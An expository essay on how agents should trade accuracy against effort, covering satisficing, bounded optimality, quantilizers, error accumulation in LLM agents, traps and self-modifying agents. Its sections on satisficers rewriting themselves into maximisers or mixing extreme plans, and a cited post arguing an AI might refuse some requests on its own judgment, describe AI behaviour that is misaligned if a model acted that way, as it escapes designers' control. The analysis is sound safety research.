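The agent should stop after three steps, because a fourth would reduce the loss by 1 but take effort worth 1.5. Another step is worth taking here as long as the remaining loss is above 3. An agent that started with a loss of 64 should take five steps, and one that started with a loss of 4 should take only one. Both would stop with a loss of 2, so an agent should think longer about a harder problem, but only to reach the same accuracy.

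An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop thinking too soon when the benefit comes from a later step. If the first step achieved nothing and the second removed the whole loss of 16, such an agent would stop at once, even though taking both steps would lose it only 3.

The remaining loss of 2 means the agent may still make a harmful mistake. It was right to stop anyway, because it would have lost more than it gained by thinking longer.

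### Looking for an option that is good enough

To apply this rule, an agent has to know how much each step will help. The economist Herbert Simon thought that people and other organisms usually don't know this. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he described an agent that sets an aspiration level, the result it would find satisfactory, and takes the first option that reaches it. In 1956 he called this "satisficing". His work began the study of bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers many different accounts of effective behaviour that depart from perfect rationality.

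Simon's main example is a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. He takes the first offer of at least $15,000. His aspiration level, the price he regards as acceptable, rises if satisfactory offers are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find.

A seller who knew the chance of every possible offer could do better. Suppose he has three days to sell, and each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day he has to take whatever he is offered, which averages $15,000. He should therefore refuse $12,000 on the second day, so if he reaches that day he can expect $16,000 on average. That means he should accept only $18,000 on the first day. Simon derived the general rule that a seller should accept an offer if it is at least as good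 as the expected result of waiting. But he pointed out that this rule requires almost complete knowledge of future offers, whereas a seller without that knowledge can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

Satisficing can also save a lot of computation. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he looked only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of the two positions he tried.

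By the satisficing standard, a choice is good if it reaches the aspiration level, so a seller who accepts $16,000 has made no mistake even if the next caller would have paid $25,000. This is reasonable when offers come one after another, but much less reasonable when he has both offers and takes the lower one. Simon answered this objection by saying that in many cases the seller never has both offers at once, and that in others the extra money may be worth so little to him that "satisfactory or not" is a fair approximation to what he wants. Neither reply covers a seller who has both offers and could use the money. If he takes $16,000, he makes a mistake by the standard of his goal and saves no thought by doing so.

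The aspiration level can itself be a mistake. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple agent that values each option by multiplying the option's share of past trials by its average result minus the aspiration level. Suppose a courier has used the river route for 60% of her trips, with an average score of 0.70, and the station route for 40%, with an average of 0.72. If her aspiration level is 0.6, the river route gets 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 and the station route gets 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.048. She keeps using the river route, which is good enough but slightly worse than the station route.

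If her aspiration level is 0.8, both routes fall short. The river route now gets −0.06 and the station route −0.032, so she switches to the station route. As she uses it more, its shortfall counts for more, until she switches back. The paper finds that an agent of this kind never settles on one option if its aspiration level is too high. An agent whose aspiration level is too low will settle for a poor option and stop looking.

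People who design software agents often satisfice too. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes a 2009 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 agents written by computer science students. Of these, 41 searched for a good price for an item and 57 played a version of Monopoly. The students' marks depended on how well their agents performed, and they could use as much computing power as they liked, but no student programmed the exact optimum. Three judges, working independently, found that about 72% of the search agents and 77% of the Monopoly agents dealt with the most urgent aims first, stopped at a satisfactory result and lowered their aspirations when they had to.

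This is good evidence about how people write such programs, but not about how much the agents lost. Some agents that searched on price alone used a round cutoff such as 800 when the calculated optimum was 789.20. An error of about 1% near the best choice usually makes very little difference to the result, so a student who stopped there may have used her time well.

### Thinking about how long to think

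Another approach is to keep maximising but take into account the time and effort that thinking requires. In 1971, I. J. Good called this type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", and called ordinary rationality type I. The agent that stopped after three steps was rational in the type II sense. By this standard, its remaining error is a mistake only if some further thought would have been worth the extra time and effort.

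To meet this standard, an agent needs metareasoning, which is reasoning about its own reasoning. A computation, like a forecast, has no value for a choice it can't change. A chess program might therefore stop examining a move once further analysis is unlikely to lead it to choose that move. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general method for doing part of this metareasoning in advance, so that a program can quickly estimate how a computation would affect its intended action.

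The obvious objection is that metareasoning also takes time. If an agent should consider whether each step of thought is worth taking, it seems it should also consider whether that question is worth considering, and so on without end. Even one extra level can add a lot to the agent's total. Suppose that each time the agent in the table considers whether to continue, its total goes up by 0.5. It does this four times, once before each of its three steps and once when it decides to stop, so its total rises from 6.5 to 8.5. An agent that always took two steps, without considering whether to continue, would have a total of 7.

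Russell and Subramanian start their theory from this problem in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They note that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original decision. They also criticise an older ideal in artificial intelligence, which requires only that an agent eventually reach the right answer, because a chess program can meet it and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

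### Choosing a program instead

Russell and Subramanian propose that designers look for the best program instead of the best deliberation for each decision. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run has higher expected utility in the situations the agent will face. Time the program spends on metareasoning counts against it like any other delay. The agent never has to prove that it is thinking for the right length of time, because it only runs the program.

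Suppose half of an agent's problems are easy, with a starting loss of 4, and half are hard, with a starting loss of 64. Each step again halves the loss, and the total is the remaining loss plus 1.5 per step. The best fixed number of steps is four, which gives a total of 6.25 on easy problems and 10 on hard ones, an average of 8.125. If the agent could tell the problems apart without adding to the total, it would take one step on the easy ones and five on the hard ones, for an average of 6.5.

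The agent might instead spend 0.5 to assess each problem once, at the start, which would bring the average to 7. If it also spent 0.5 after every step to reconsider, the average would be 8.5, which is worse than always taking four steps. A designer can compare these programs before the agent runs, and should choose the one that assesses each problem once.

Reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, face the same choice with every question. A model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it uses the right number of steps. To find out, a tester could stop the model at different points on easy and hard questions, and see whether it stops on its own near the point where further steps would add too little accuracy to justify the extra computation.

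Russell and Subramanian illustrate their theory with a machine that reads addresses on letters and sends each letter to a bin. If it hasn't dealt with one letter before the next arrives, it jams. The designer can choose from several procedures, each with a running time and an expected quality. If there is a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after that reduction. The table above is an example of this, with each number of steps treated as a separate procedure.

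When the deadline is uncertain, the most accurate procedure may not be the best one to run. In one example, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, and a procedure that hasn't finished by then has a value of zero. The 0.7 procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing, so its expected value is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 0.5 procedure has a 50% chance, so its expected value is higher, at 0.25.

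A letter put in a bin that doesn't match its address is still a mistake. Under bounded optimality, though, the program is at fault only if the machine could have run another program that did better over all its letters. This standard is more useful to a designer than perfection because some program always meets it.

Bounded optimality gives agents a standard they can meet, but it doesn't give designers a general way to find the programs that meet it. Designers still have to decide how long to search for the best program, so the regress might seem only to have moved to them. Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot name the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory. But the designer does that search once, while the agent may use the result for millions of decisions. A program can also be bounded optimal even if nobody ever proves that it is.

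The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar standard to people. In resource-rational analysis, which they set out in 2020, a good mental strategy is the one that makes the best use of the brain's limited time and computing power. Such a strategy may produce a biased judgement if any way of removing the bias would take more time and computing power than the improvement is worth. A person isn't irrational for making that judgement, even though it is inaccurate.

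Under this approach, almost any error looks rational if the analyst can choose the penalty for each step of thinking. In the first example, an agent that stopped after two steps would seem to have stopped too early. But if the true penalty per step were 3 instead of 1.5, the totals for one, two and three steps would be 11, 10 and 11, and the agent would have stopped at the right time. To test whether the agent is resource-rational, the analyst has to measure the penalty independently of when the agent stops.

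### When the stated goal may be wrong

So far, more thought has always led to a better choice, and the only question was whether the improvement was worth the time and effort. This assumes the agent has the right goal. If a designer has left something important out of the goal, an agent that searches harder may find an action that scores better but does more harm. It might then be best to stop searching early, even if thinking took no time or effort.

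Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed quantilizers for this situation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top part of the distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

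Suppose a human trader is equally likely to choose any of a thousand plans, with profits of £1, £2 and so on up to £1,000. The most profitable plan also causes a crash that costs other people £1,000, a loss that isn't part of the trader's goal. The other plans harm nobody.

| Agent | Average profit | Average harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trader | £500.50 | £1 | £499.50 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | £950.50 | £10 | £940.50 |
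| 0.01-quantilizer | £995.50 | £100 | £895.50 |
| Maximiser | £1,000 | £1,000 | £0 |

The 0.1-quantilizer does ten times as much harm as the trader on average. It discards 90% of the base distribution, so each remaining action becomes ten times as likely. The expected harm can therefore rise at most tenfold, whatever the designer forgot, provided that no action's harm is negative. For a 0.01-quantilizer the limit is a hundredfold. If the crash had been one of the less profitable plans, both quantilizers would have avoided it.

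As *Explained simply quantilizers* roughly summarizes it, Taylor proved that no method does better than quantilizing if all the designer knows about the hidden harm is that the base distribution keeps it within some limit on average. A simpler method is to draw several actions from the base distribution and take the best. With ten draws, the expected harm is again at most ten times the trader's, since carrying out one of the plans can't do more harm than carrying out all ten. In the example, this method would make about £910 on average, compared with £950.50 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

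The guarantee is weak for mistakes that are common in the base distribution. If people make some mistake 5% of the time, and the stated goal happens to reward it, a 0.1-quantilizer may make it 50% of the time. *When to use quantilization* therefore assumes that people who write a goal may forget some possible failures, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. This seems optimistic, since people often repeat a mistake because they haven't noticed it.

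MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One problem is that the limit applies to each decision separately. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual choices in a row, and a person makes each one time in ten, so that they cause the disaster one time in a hundred. If both choices score highly, a 0.1-quantilizer may make them every time, causing the disaster a hundred times as often. To keep the tenfold limit, the agent would have to quantilize over whole plans rather than individual choices.

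A quantilizer usually takes an action that it ranks below another option, so it deliberately makes mistakes by the standard of its stated goal. Those choices may still be the best available by its designer's standard.

### Whether a satisficer would stay one

Satisficing looks simpler but may not offer the same protection. An agent that is content with a modest result doesn't need extreme plans, but Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that it could still have reason to become a maximiser. He considered an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a target, and that can change its own program. A maximiser expects at least as much utility as a satisficer in the same position, so if the satisficer has a plan that reaches the target, turning itself into a maximiser would reach it too. If the plan is complicated and the change is easy, the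 change may be the simplest way to satisfice.

This shows only that the satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser, which is weaker than showing that it would prefer to. But a designer worried about extreme plans still has a problem, because nothing in the agent's goal rules them out.

Armstrong also endorsed a stronger example from a reader. Sally enters a game show with a target of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she can turn them down and get 10 instead. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so her expected total at the start is 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser, she would hold out for 10, which raises her expected total to 9. Rewriting herself as a maximiser is therefore the only way she can reach her target.

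She would have other options if we changed her design a little. If she could commit to a plan at the start, she could decide to refuse the 9 without having to rewrite herself, although she would then act as a maximiser would. Simon's satisficer could also lower its aspiration level to 8.5.

Another reply is to put the limit into the utility function, so that Sally values 10 paperclips no more than she values 9. Her expected utility is then 8.5 whatever she does after winning, so she has no reason to change. Armstrong answers that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. It might keep counting its paperclips obsessively to become ever more certain that it had enough.

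*Reflective stability* calls a satisficer of expected utility "reflectively consistent", because it would approve of building another satisficer, but not "reflectively stable", because it might also approve of building a maximiser. Armstrong's *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* denies that satisficers are even reflectively consistent. Sally's case supports Armstrong, since a second satisficer in her place would also fall short of the target. A satisficer is reflectively consistent only when a satisficing successor can be expected to do well enough.

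Quantilizers are less exposed to this problem. Building a maximiser is a good way to satisfice, but it is not usually a good way to pick at random from the better actions a person might take. If a person would build a maximiser in one decision in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer would build one in at most one decision in 100,000.

Armstrong's own alternative is an agent that keeps its expected utility between two bounds. If it aims for between 4 and 6, it can't become a maximiser that expects 10. However, as he points out in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), it could mix an extreme plan with a useless one. If the extreme plan yields 10 and doing nothing yields 0, the agent can meet its goal by tossing a coin between them, which gives an expected utility of 5. There is still a 50% chance that it will carry out the plan its designer feared.

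*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes agents that keep the expected values of several quantities within an acceptable set, and use separate performance and safety criteria to choose among the policies that do so. A criterion that penalised wide variation in results would rule out the coin toss. But the designer still has to think of that criterion, and may omit something from the list of criteria as easily as from the original goal.

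## Checking whether small mistakes add up or become permanent

Deciding how much effort to spend on accuracy usually means estimating the harm from each mistake separately. Those estimates can be badly wrong if the agent repeats a mistake over many steps, cannot undo it, passes it on to later versions of itself, or shares it with thousands of other agents.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of making an error at each step of a task, and any error ruins the task. It succeeds 86% of the time over three steps, but only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the time over 100 steps. If it repairs nine errors in ten before they do damage, the effective error rate falls to 0.5% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%.

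In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task an agent can complete. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it can complete about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with probability *s*. For an even chance of success, that is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would barely show up in a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long.

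The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the agent never corrects an error. To test the first assumption, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it had to answer without reasoning first.

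Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just due to early errors making later totals wrong.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they put in, the less accurate the models became. Larger models handled a long history better. Those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 if all the earlier answers were right, but they too got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because language models learn to produce a likely continuation of a text, and after a run of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

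Models that reasoned before each answer were an exception. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, that would require about 99.99% accuracy per step.

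Later work suggests that reasoning does not fully remove the problem. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, either put a wrong answer into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply and asked the question again, or had the user suggest the wrong answer. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then did up to 38% worse on spatial mathematics and 40% worse on coding, even though Gemini was allowed to reason. Performance usually fell further as the mistake appeared more often.

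The wrong answers in the running-total experiment were answers to earlier turns, whereas Nam and colleagues showed the model a wrong answer to the question it had to solve. A reasoning model might be unaffected by earlier mistakes in a sum but still be influenced by a wrong answer to the question it is solving.

Errors can also accumulate within the reasoning. According to *FoE* (2026), a wrong intermediate result often leads to further errors because the model reuses it. Many of the model's later "corrections" change the wording but keep the wrong value. Reasoning may therefore protect a model from mistakes in its earlier answers but also introduce new ones.

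### Repairing errors along the way

If seeing old errors causes an agent to make new ones, a designer could delete the old ones from its history. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced this self-conditioning in models without reasoning. But their task had no consequences outside the conversation. When a mistake does have such consequences, deleting the record of it doesn't undo them, just as correcting a delivery log doesn't retrieve a parcel left at the wrong house.

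Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They took 319 situations in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, had saved a wrong entry. They then had another model take over and measured the share of the next few entries it got right. This share was 51% when the model received a note with no information, and 66% when it received a note of the same length that truthfully described the error and gave the correct value. When the researchers instead changed the history so that the agent seemed to have saved the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The correct value was visible in both cases, but the false record gave the new model no reason to fix the wrong entry.

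The two edits differed in other ways, such as who appeared to be the author, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of the falsehood. In a second experiment, an agent tried to change a database and then received a message that the change had succeeded or that it had failed. The experiment also varied whether the change had actually happened. The success message gave the agent a clean history, but this helped only when the message was true. It raised the rate of completed tasks from 38% to 49% when the change had happened, and lowered it from 45% to 28% when it had not.

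One correction does not always last. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model had to keep count of the messages it received, and a reminder gave it the correct number right after its first error. Fifteen runs had an error. The model recovered for at least five steps in eight of them, but went wrong again in four of those eight. In five runs, the reminder had no visible effect. When the model got a reminder at every step, it made no counting errors in the episodes tested.

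With enough checking, very long tasks are possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a puzzle of over a million steps without an error. It gave each step to a separate agent, made several attempts at the step, and chose the answer by vote. Voting makes errors at each step less likely. For example, if each attempt is wrong 5% of the time, all wrong attempts give the same answer, and the first answer to get three votes wins, then the wrong answer wins about 0.12% of the time. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 0.6% with one attempt per step to about 89%.

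This calculation assumes that the attempts fail independently. If a step is confusing enough that most attempts make the same mistake, voting will confirm it. Checking each step as it happens also helps, because errors are hard to locate afterwards. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six advanced models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that they struggled to identify the step at which a long run had gone wrong. The longest runs were the hardest.

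### Whether AI agents have a half-life

These experiments used tasks made up of many similar steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same idea to more realistic work. It used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on how often AI agents completed 170 tasks in software and related fields, and how long those tasks took people.

Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, so the agent has a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord thought this suggested that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

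The model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, had an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks and a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks, a ratio of about a quarter. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that, across models, tasks completed 80% of the time were between a sixth and a quarter as long as those completed half the time, so agents failed on fairly short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict.

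Hamilton (2026) therefore tried a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task. The success rate on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ), where λ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. It falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew his claim that the rate is constant.

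This seems to contradict the running-total experiment, where models became less accurate as they went on. But the apparent decline in the failure rate may come from comparing different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. An agent will complete 60% of one-hour tasks. It will complete 81% of the easy two-hour tasks and 9% of the hard ones, for an average of 45%. The second hour then looks safer than the first, with a 75% chance of getting through it instead of 60%, even though the chance of failure stays the same within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

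Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem is general. Under a standard model of how tasks differ in difficulty, Hamilton's curves are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Running each task several times can help distinguish these possibilities, because it shows how much tasks differ. But this method also assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task.

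Zhao tested that assumption with a chain of simple calculations in which each result fed into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got every step of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have caused most of the difference, although they added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text). A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the same steps in a longer task. For at least some of the problems, failures also came faster in the second half of a run than in the first.

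Zhao's tasks were artificial and the two models were fairly small, so we cannot conclude that the rate of failure rises in METR's tasks. But the claim that it falls is no longer well supported. A half-life is still a convenient way to estimate an agent's success on tasks somewhat longer or shorter than those it completes half the time, but it is unsuitable for estimating which tasks an agent can complete with very high reliability. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet the tasks that agents can complete with 99% reliability are only a twentieth as long under Hamilton's curve as under METR's.

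Designers should not rely on the final success rate alone to tell whether errors accumulate. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at a few fixed checkpoints. Designers can also give the agent short and long versions of the same task and check whether it does worse on the shared steps in the long version.

### Why learning requires wrong choices

In all these cases the agent could in principle go back and repair its error. Before discussing errors it cannot repair, we need to explain why a sensible agent would make a wrong choice on purpose.

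*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the example of a two-armed bandit, which is a slot machine with two levers. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and the other does so with probability 1/3. An agent that knew these odds would always pull the first lever, but an agent that doesn't know them can only find out by trying both.

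Suppose an agent pulls each of two levers once and then always pulls whichever has the higher average so far. One time in nine, the better lever pays nothing on its first pull and the worse lever pays 1. The better lever then has an average of 0, and the worse lever's average always stays above 0, so the agent keeps pulling the worse lever forever. Over 1,000 pulls, it earns about 333 less than an agent that knew the odds. Since this happens one time in nine, it adds about 37 to the expected loss.

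Now suppose the agent tries each lever 30 times before it commits to one. The 30 pulls of the worse lever lose it 10 on average. There is about a 0.4% chance that it then commits to the wrong lever, which adds a little over 1 to the average loss. Its expected regret, or total shortfall against the best policy it could have followed, is therefore about 11. Someone who knew the odds would call all 30 pulls of the worse lever mistakes, but a policy that includes them does much better than one that tries to avoid them.

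If the game never ends, the agent should keep testing the lever that looks worse, but less and less often. Its total regret will still grow, but its average regret per pull will approach zero. Much of the work in reinforcement learning theory is about proving guarantees of this kind.

### Traps

Most of these guarantees assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. In such an environment, Cohen and colleagues write, "every mistake can be recovered from". The guarantees fail if the environment contains a trap, a state that the agent can enter by mistake and cannot leave.

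Suppose an agent faces two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 a day forever, and the other leads to a room that gives nothing. The agent doesn't know which is which. However it chooses, it has at least a 50% chance of picking the wrong door in at least one arrangement of the rooms. In that arrangement, its average regret after *n* days is at least *n*/2, so its regret per day never shrinks. It can't learn from the mistake because it will never face the choice again. If it could get a reward of 0.6 a day by staying outside, it would do better on average never to open either door.

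Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about agents that have to learn in any environment a computer could simulate. They consider agents whose prospects eventually become as good as the best policy's would be from the same situation, a property called strong asymptotic optimality. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an action that has always seemed useless may turn out to be the best. But if an action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts.

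The theorem states that any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of reach. An agent will therefore either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues regard that inability as a kind of incapacity. The proof assumes that the environment doesn't offer nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring.

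A designer who only checks whether an agent is doing as well as it can from its present position will judge a trapped agent optimal, because the best policy would do no better from inside the trap. To notice the damage, the designer has to check which options the agent has lost since it started.

The theorem concerns agents that start without ruling out any computable environment. An agent that already knows which levers are dangerous doesn't need to try them. Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help most often when it expects to learn a lot. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Avoiding traps then depends on the mentor knowing where they are.

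The 2025 post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* applies a similar idea to AI systems far more capable than people. In replies to readers, its author argues that practical skill comes from trying things, so a superintelligence attempting something radically new will have no existing knowledge to rely on and might accidentally kill everyone through a mistake in very advanced physics. One reader pointed out that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem was wrong, and that such mistakes don't stop people from being vastly superior to chimpanzees. However, Wiles repaired his proof, so his mistake was not a trap.

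Other readers objected that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from existing data, or test its plans in simulations. This is a good reply to the claim that existing knowledge cannot help, since an engineer can calculate that a new kind of bridge would collapse without having to build it. But the simulation has to be right about the trap, and the theorem about agents and world models allows a highly capable agent to be wrong about rare events. The author also suggests that an AI that understood this danger might refuse some of our requests, which would be reasonable for the same reason as staying outside the two doors.

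### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can change its own program may make a small mistake permanent. Everitt and others showed in 2016 that this ability does not harm a perfectly rational agent that judges each change by its current goal. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak examined what happens if the agent is not quite perfectly rational.

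Their agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward at the next step counts for 90% as much as the same reward now, so the most the agent can expect in total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose that its choices at the start may fall short of the best possible by up to 0.01, and that it can rewrite itself so that it does nothing useful from step 67 onwards. At step 67 it would lose the full 10 it could still have earned, but discounted back to the start, that loss is only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01. The agent can therefore make the change and stay within its margin of error.

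In general, if the agent's initial shortfall is at most ε and its discount factor is γ, the expected loss from step *t* onwards can be as much as ε/γ^(*t*−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ). In the example, this bound grows about tenfold every 22 steps until it reaches the maximum.

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step onwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

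Tětek and colleagues compare this with agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. If such an agent misjudges the value of each step by up to 0.01, it can lose at most 0.2 from any step onwards. If the probabilities it assigns to its next observation are off by up to 0.01, it can lose at most about 1.65. These limits are higher than 0.01 but do not grow over time. An agent that always chooses the option it estimates to be best will not rewrite itself in a way it expects to be worse, and its estimates stay nearly right. The same is true of an agent with a slightly wrong discount factor.

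The result depends on several assumptions. The agent can make any change to its program at any time. Its goal and beliefs do not refer to these changes, and the changes do not directly affect the world. Nobody can correct the agent, it runs indefinitely, and it is separate from its environment. The growing losses are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues prove that an agent can lose nearly this much, but not that a typical agent will.

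The agent's discounting matters at least as much as its imperfection. By its own standard, the agent never loses more than 0.01, so the later collapse matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does. Designers may well care more, because they often add discounting just to make planning easier.

A fixed program could also work well for 66 steps and then stop, and its total from the start would still fall short of the best possible result by less than 0.01. The agent that cannot rewrite itself is safe only because Tětek and colleagues assume that it stays within ε of the best possible result in every situation. To prevent the loss from building up, somebody can test each new version from the moment it would take over and reject any that falls short by more than 0.01 from then on. A test that measures only the total from the agent's starting point would not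 prevent the collapse.

### A mistake that many agents share

A mistake that barely harms each agent can also have a large effect when many agents make it together. The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued in 1985 that such mistakes can noticeably shift a whole market. This is possible because a small error causes each agent a loss proportional to the square of the error, as with the courier's departure time, but affects the market in proportion to the error itself.

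Suppose 1,000 farmers grow wheat, and it costs each of them £*q*²/2 to grow *q* tonnes. If the price is £100 a tonne, a farmer profits most by growing 100 tonnes, which earns her £5,000. A farmer who grows 105 tonnes by mistake earns £4,987.50. That is £12.50 less, or 0.25%, and she might never notice.

Now suppose that every farmer grows 5 tonnes more than is best at the going price, and that the price falls by £2 for each extra tonne the average farmer sells. The price settles at about £96.67, and each farmer grows about 101.67 tonnes and makes about £4,660. That is £340 less than if nobody had made the mistake, but a farmer who corrected only her own mistake would recover just £12.50. Halving the error to 2.5 tonnes would cut the loss from each farmer's own mistake to a quarter, but would only halve the drop in price.

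Most of what the farmers lose goes to the people who buy the wheat, so the two groups together lose only about £4 per farmer. The combined loss is this small because the market was working well to begin with. If each tonne did £30 of damage to a river and no farmer had to pay for it, the extra wheat would do about £50 of damage per farmer, four times what the mistake costs the farmer who makes it.

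The effect also depends on the farmers making the same mistake. If each were equally likely to grow 5 tonnes too much or 5 tonnes too little, independently of the others, the errors would mostly cancel and the price would typically move by only about 10p. Farmers who all follow one AI model's advice are more likely to err in the same direction. Someone who tests the model on a single farm will find a loss of £12.50, but has to look at the price of wheat to find the rest of the loss.

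## Deciding which mistakes an artificial agent may make

Most mistakes do too little harm to justify the effort of preventing them, so the designer of an artificial agent has to choose which ones to prevent. One practical method is to list the mistakes the agent could make and decide whether to permit each one, have someone repair it, or block it. The decision depends on how much harm the mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it, and whether anyone would notice it in time.

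Suppose a small plumbing and heating firm uses an agent to answer customers, book visits and pay suppliers. Part of the designer's list might look like this.

| Mistake | Cost | Can anyone undo it? | Who would notice? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspells a street in an internal note | Almost nothing | Yes | Probably nobody | Permit |
| Books a visit for the wrong day | £40 and a customer's morning | Yes, until the day | The customer, on reading the confirmation | Repair |
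| Pays an invoice twice | £600 | Usually, through a refund | The bookkeeper, within a month | Repair |
| Pays a fraudster who has sent false bank details | £8,000 | No | The real supplier, weeks later | Block |
| Tells a customer that a smell of gas can wait until Monday | Possibly several lives | No | Perhaps nobody in time | Block |

A designer deciding which mistakes to permit has to count harm to people outside the firm. If the agent's task is to fill the engineers' diaries, a visit on Monday fills them as well as a visit today. A designer who rated mistakes only by their effect on that task would let the agent wrongly book a visit for Monday instead of today, even if the delay could hurt someone.

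Noticing a mistake helps only if somebody can still repair it. The real supplier will notice the missing £8,000, but by then the money will be gone. A designer can sometimes provide a way to repair a mistake. If the agent deletes the customer records, the firm may never recover them, but with a nightly backup it would lose at most one day's entries.

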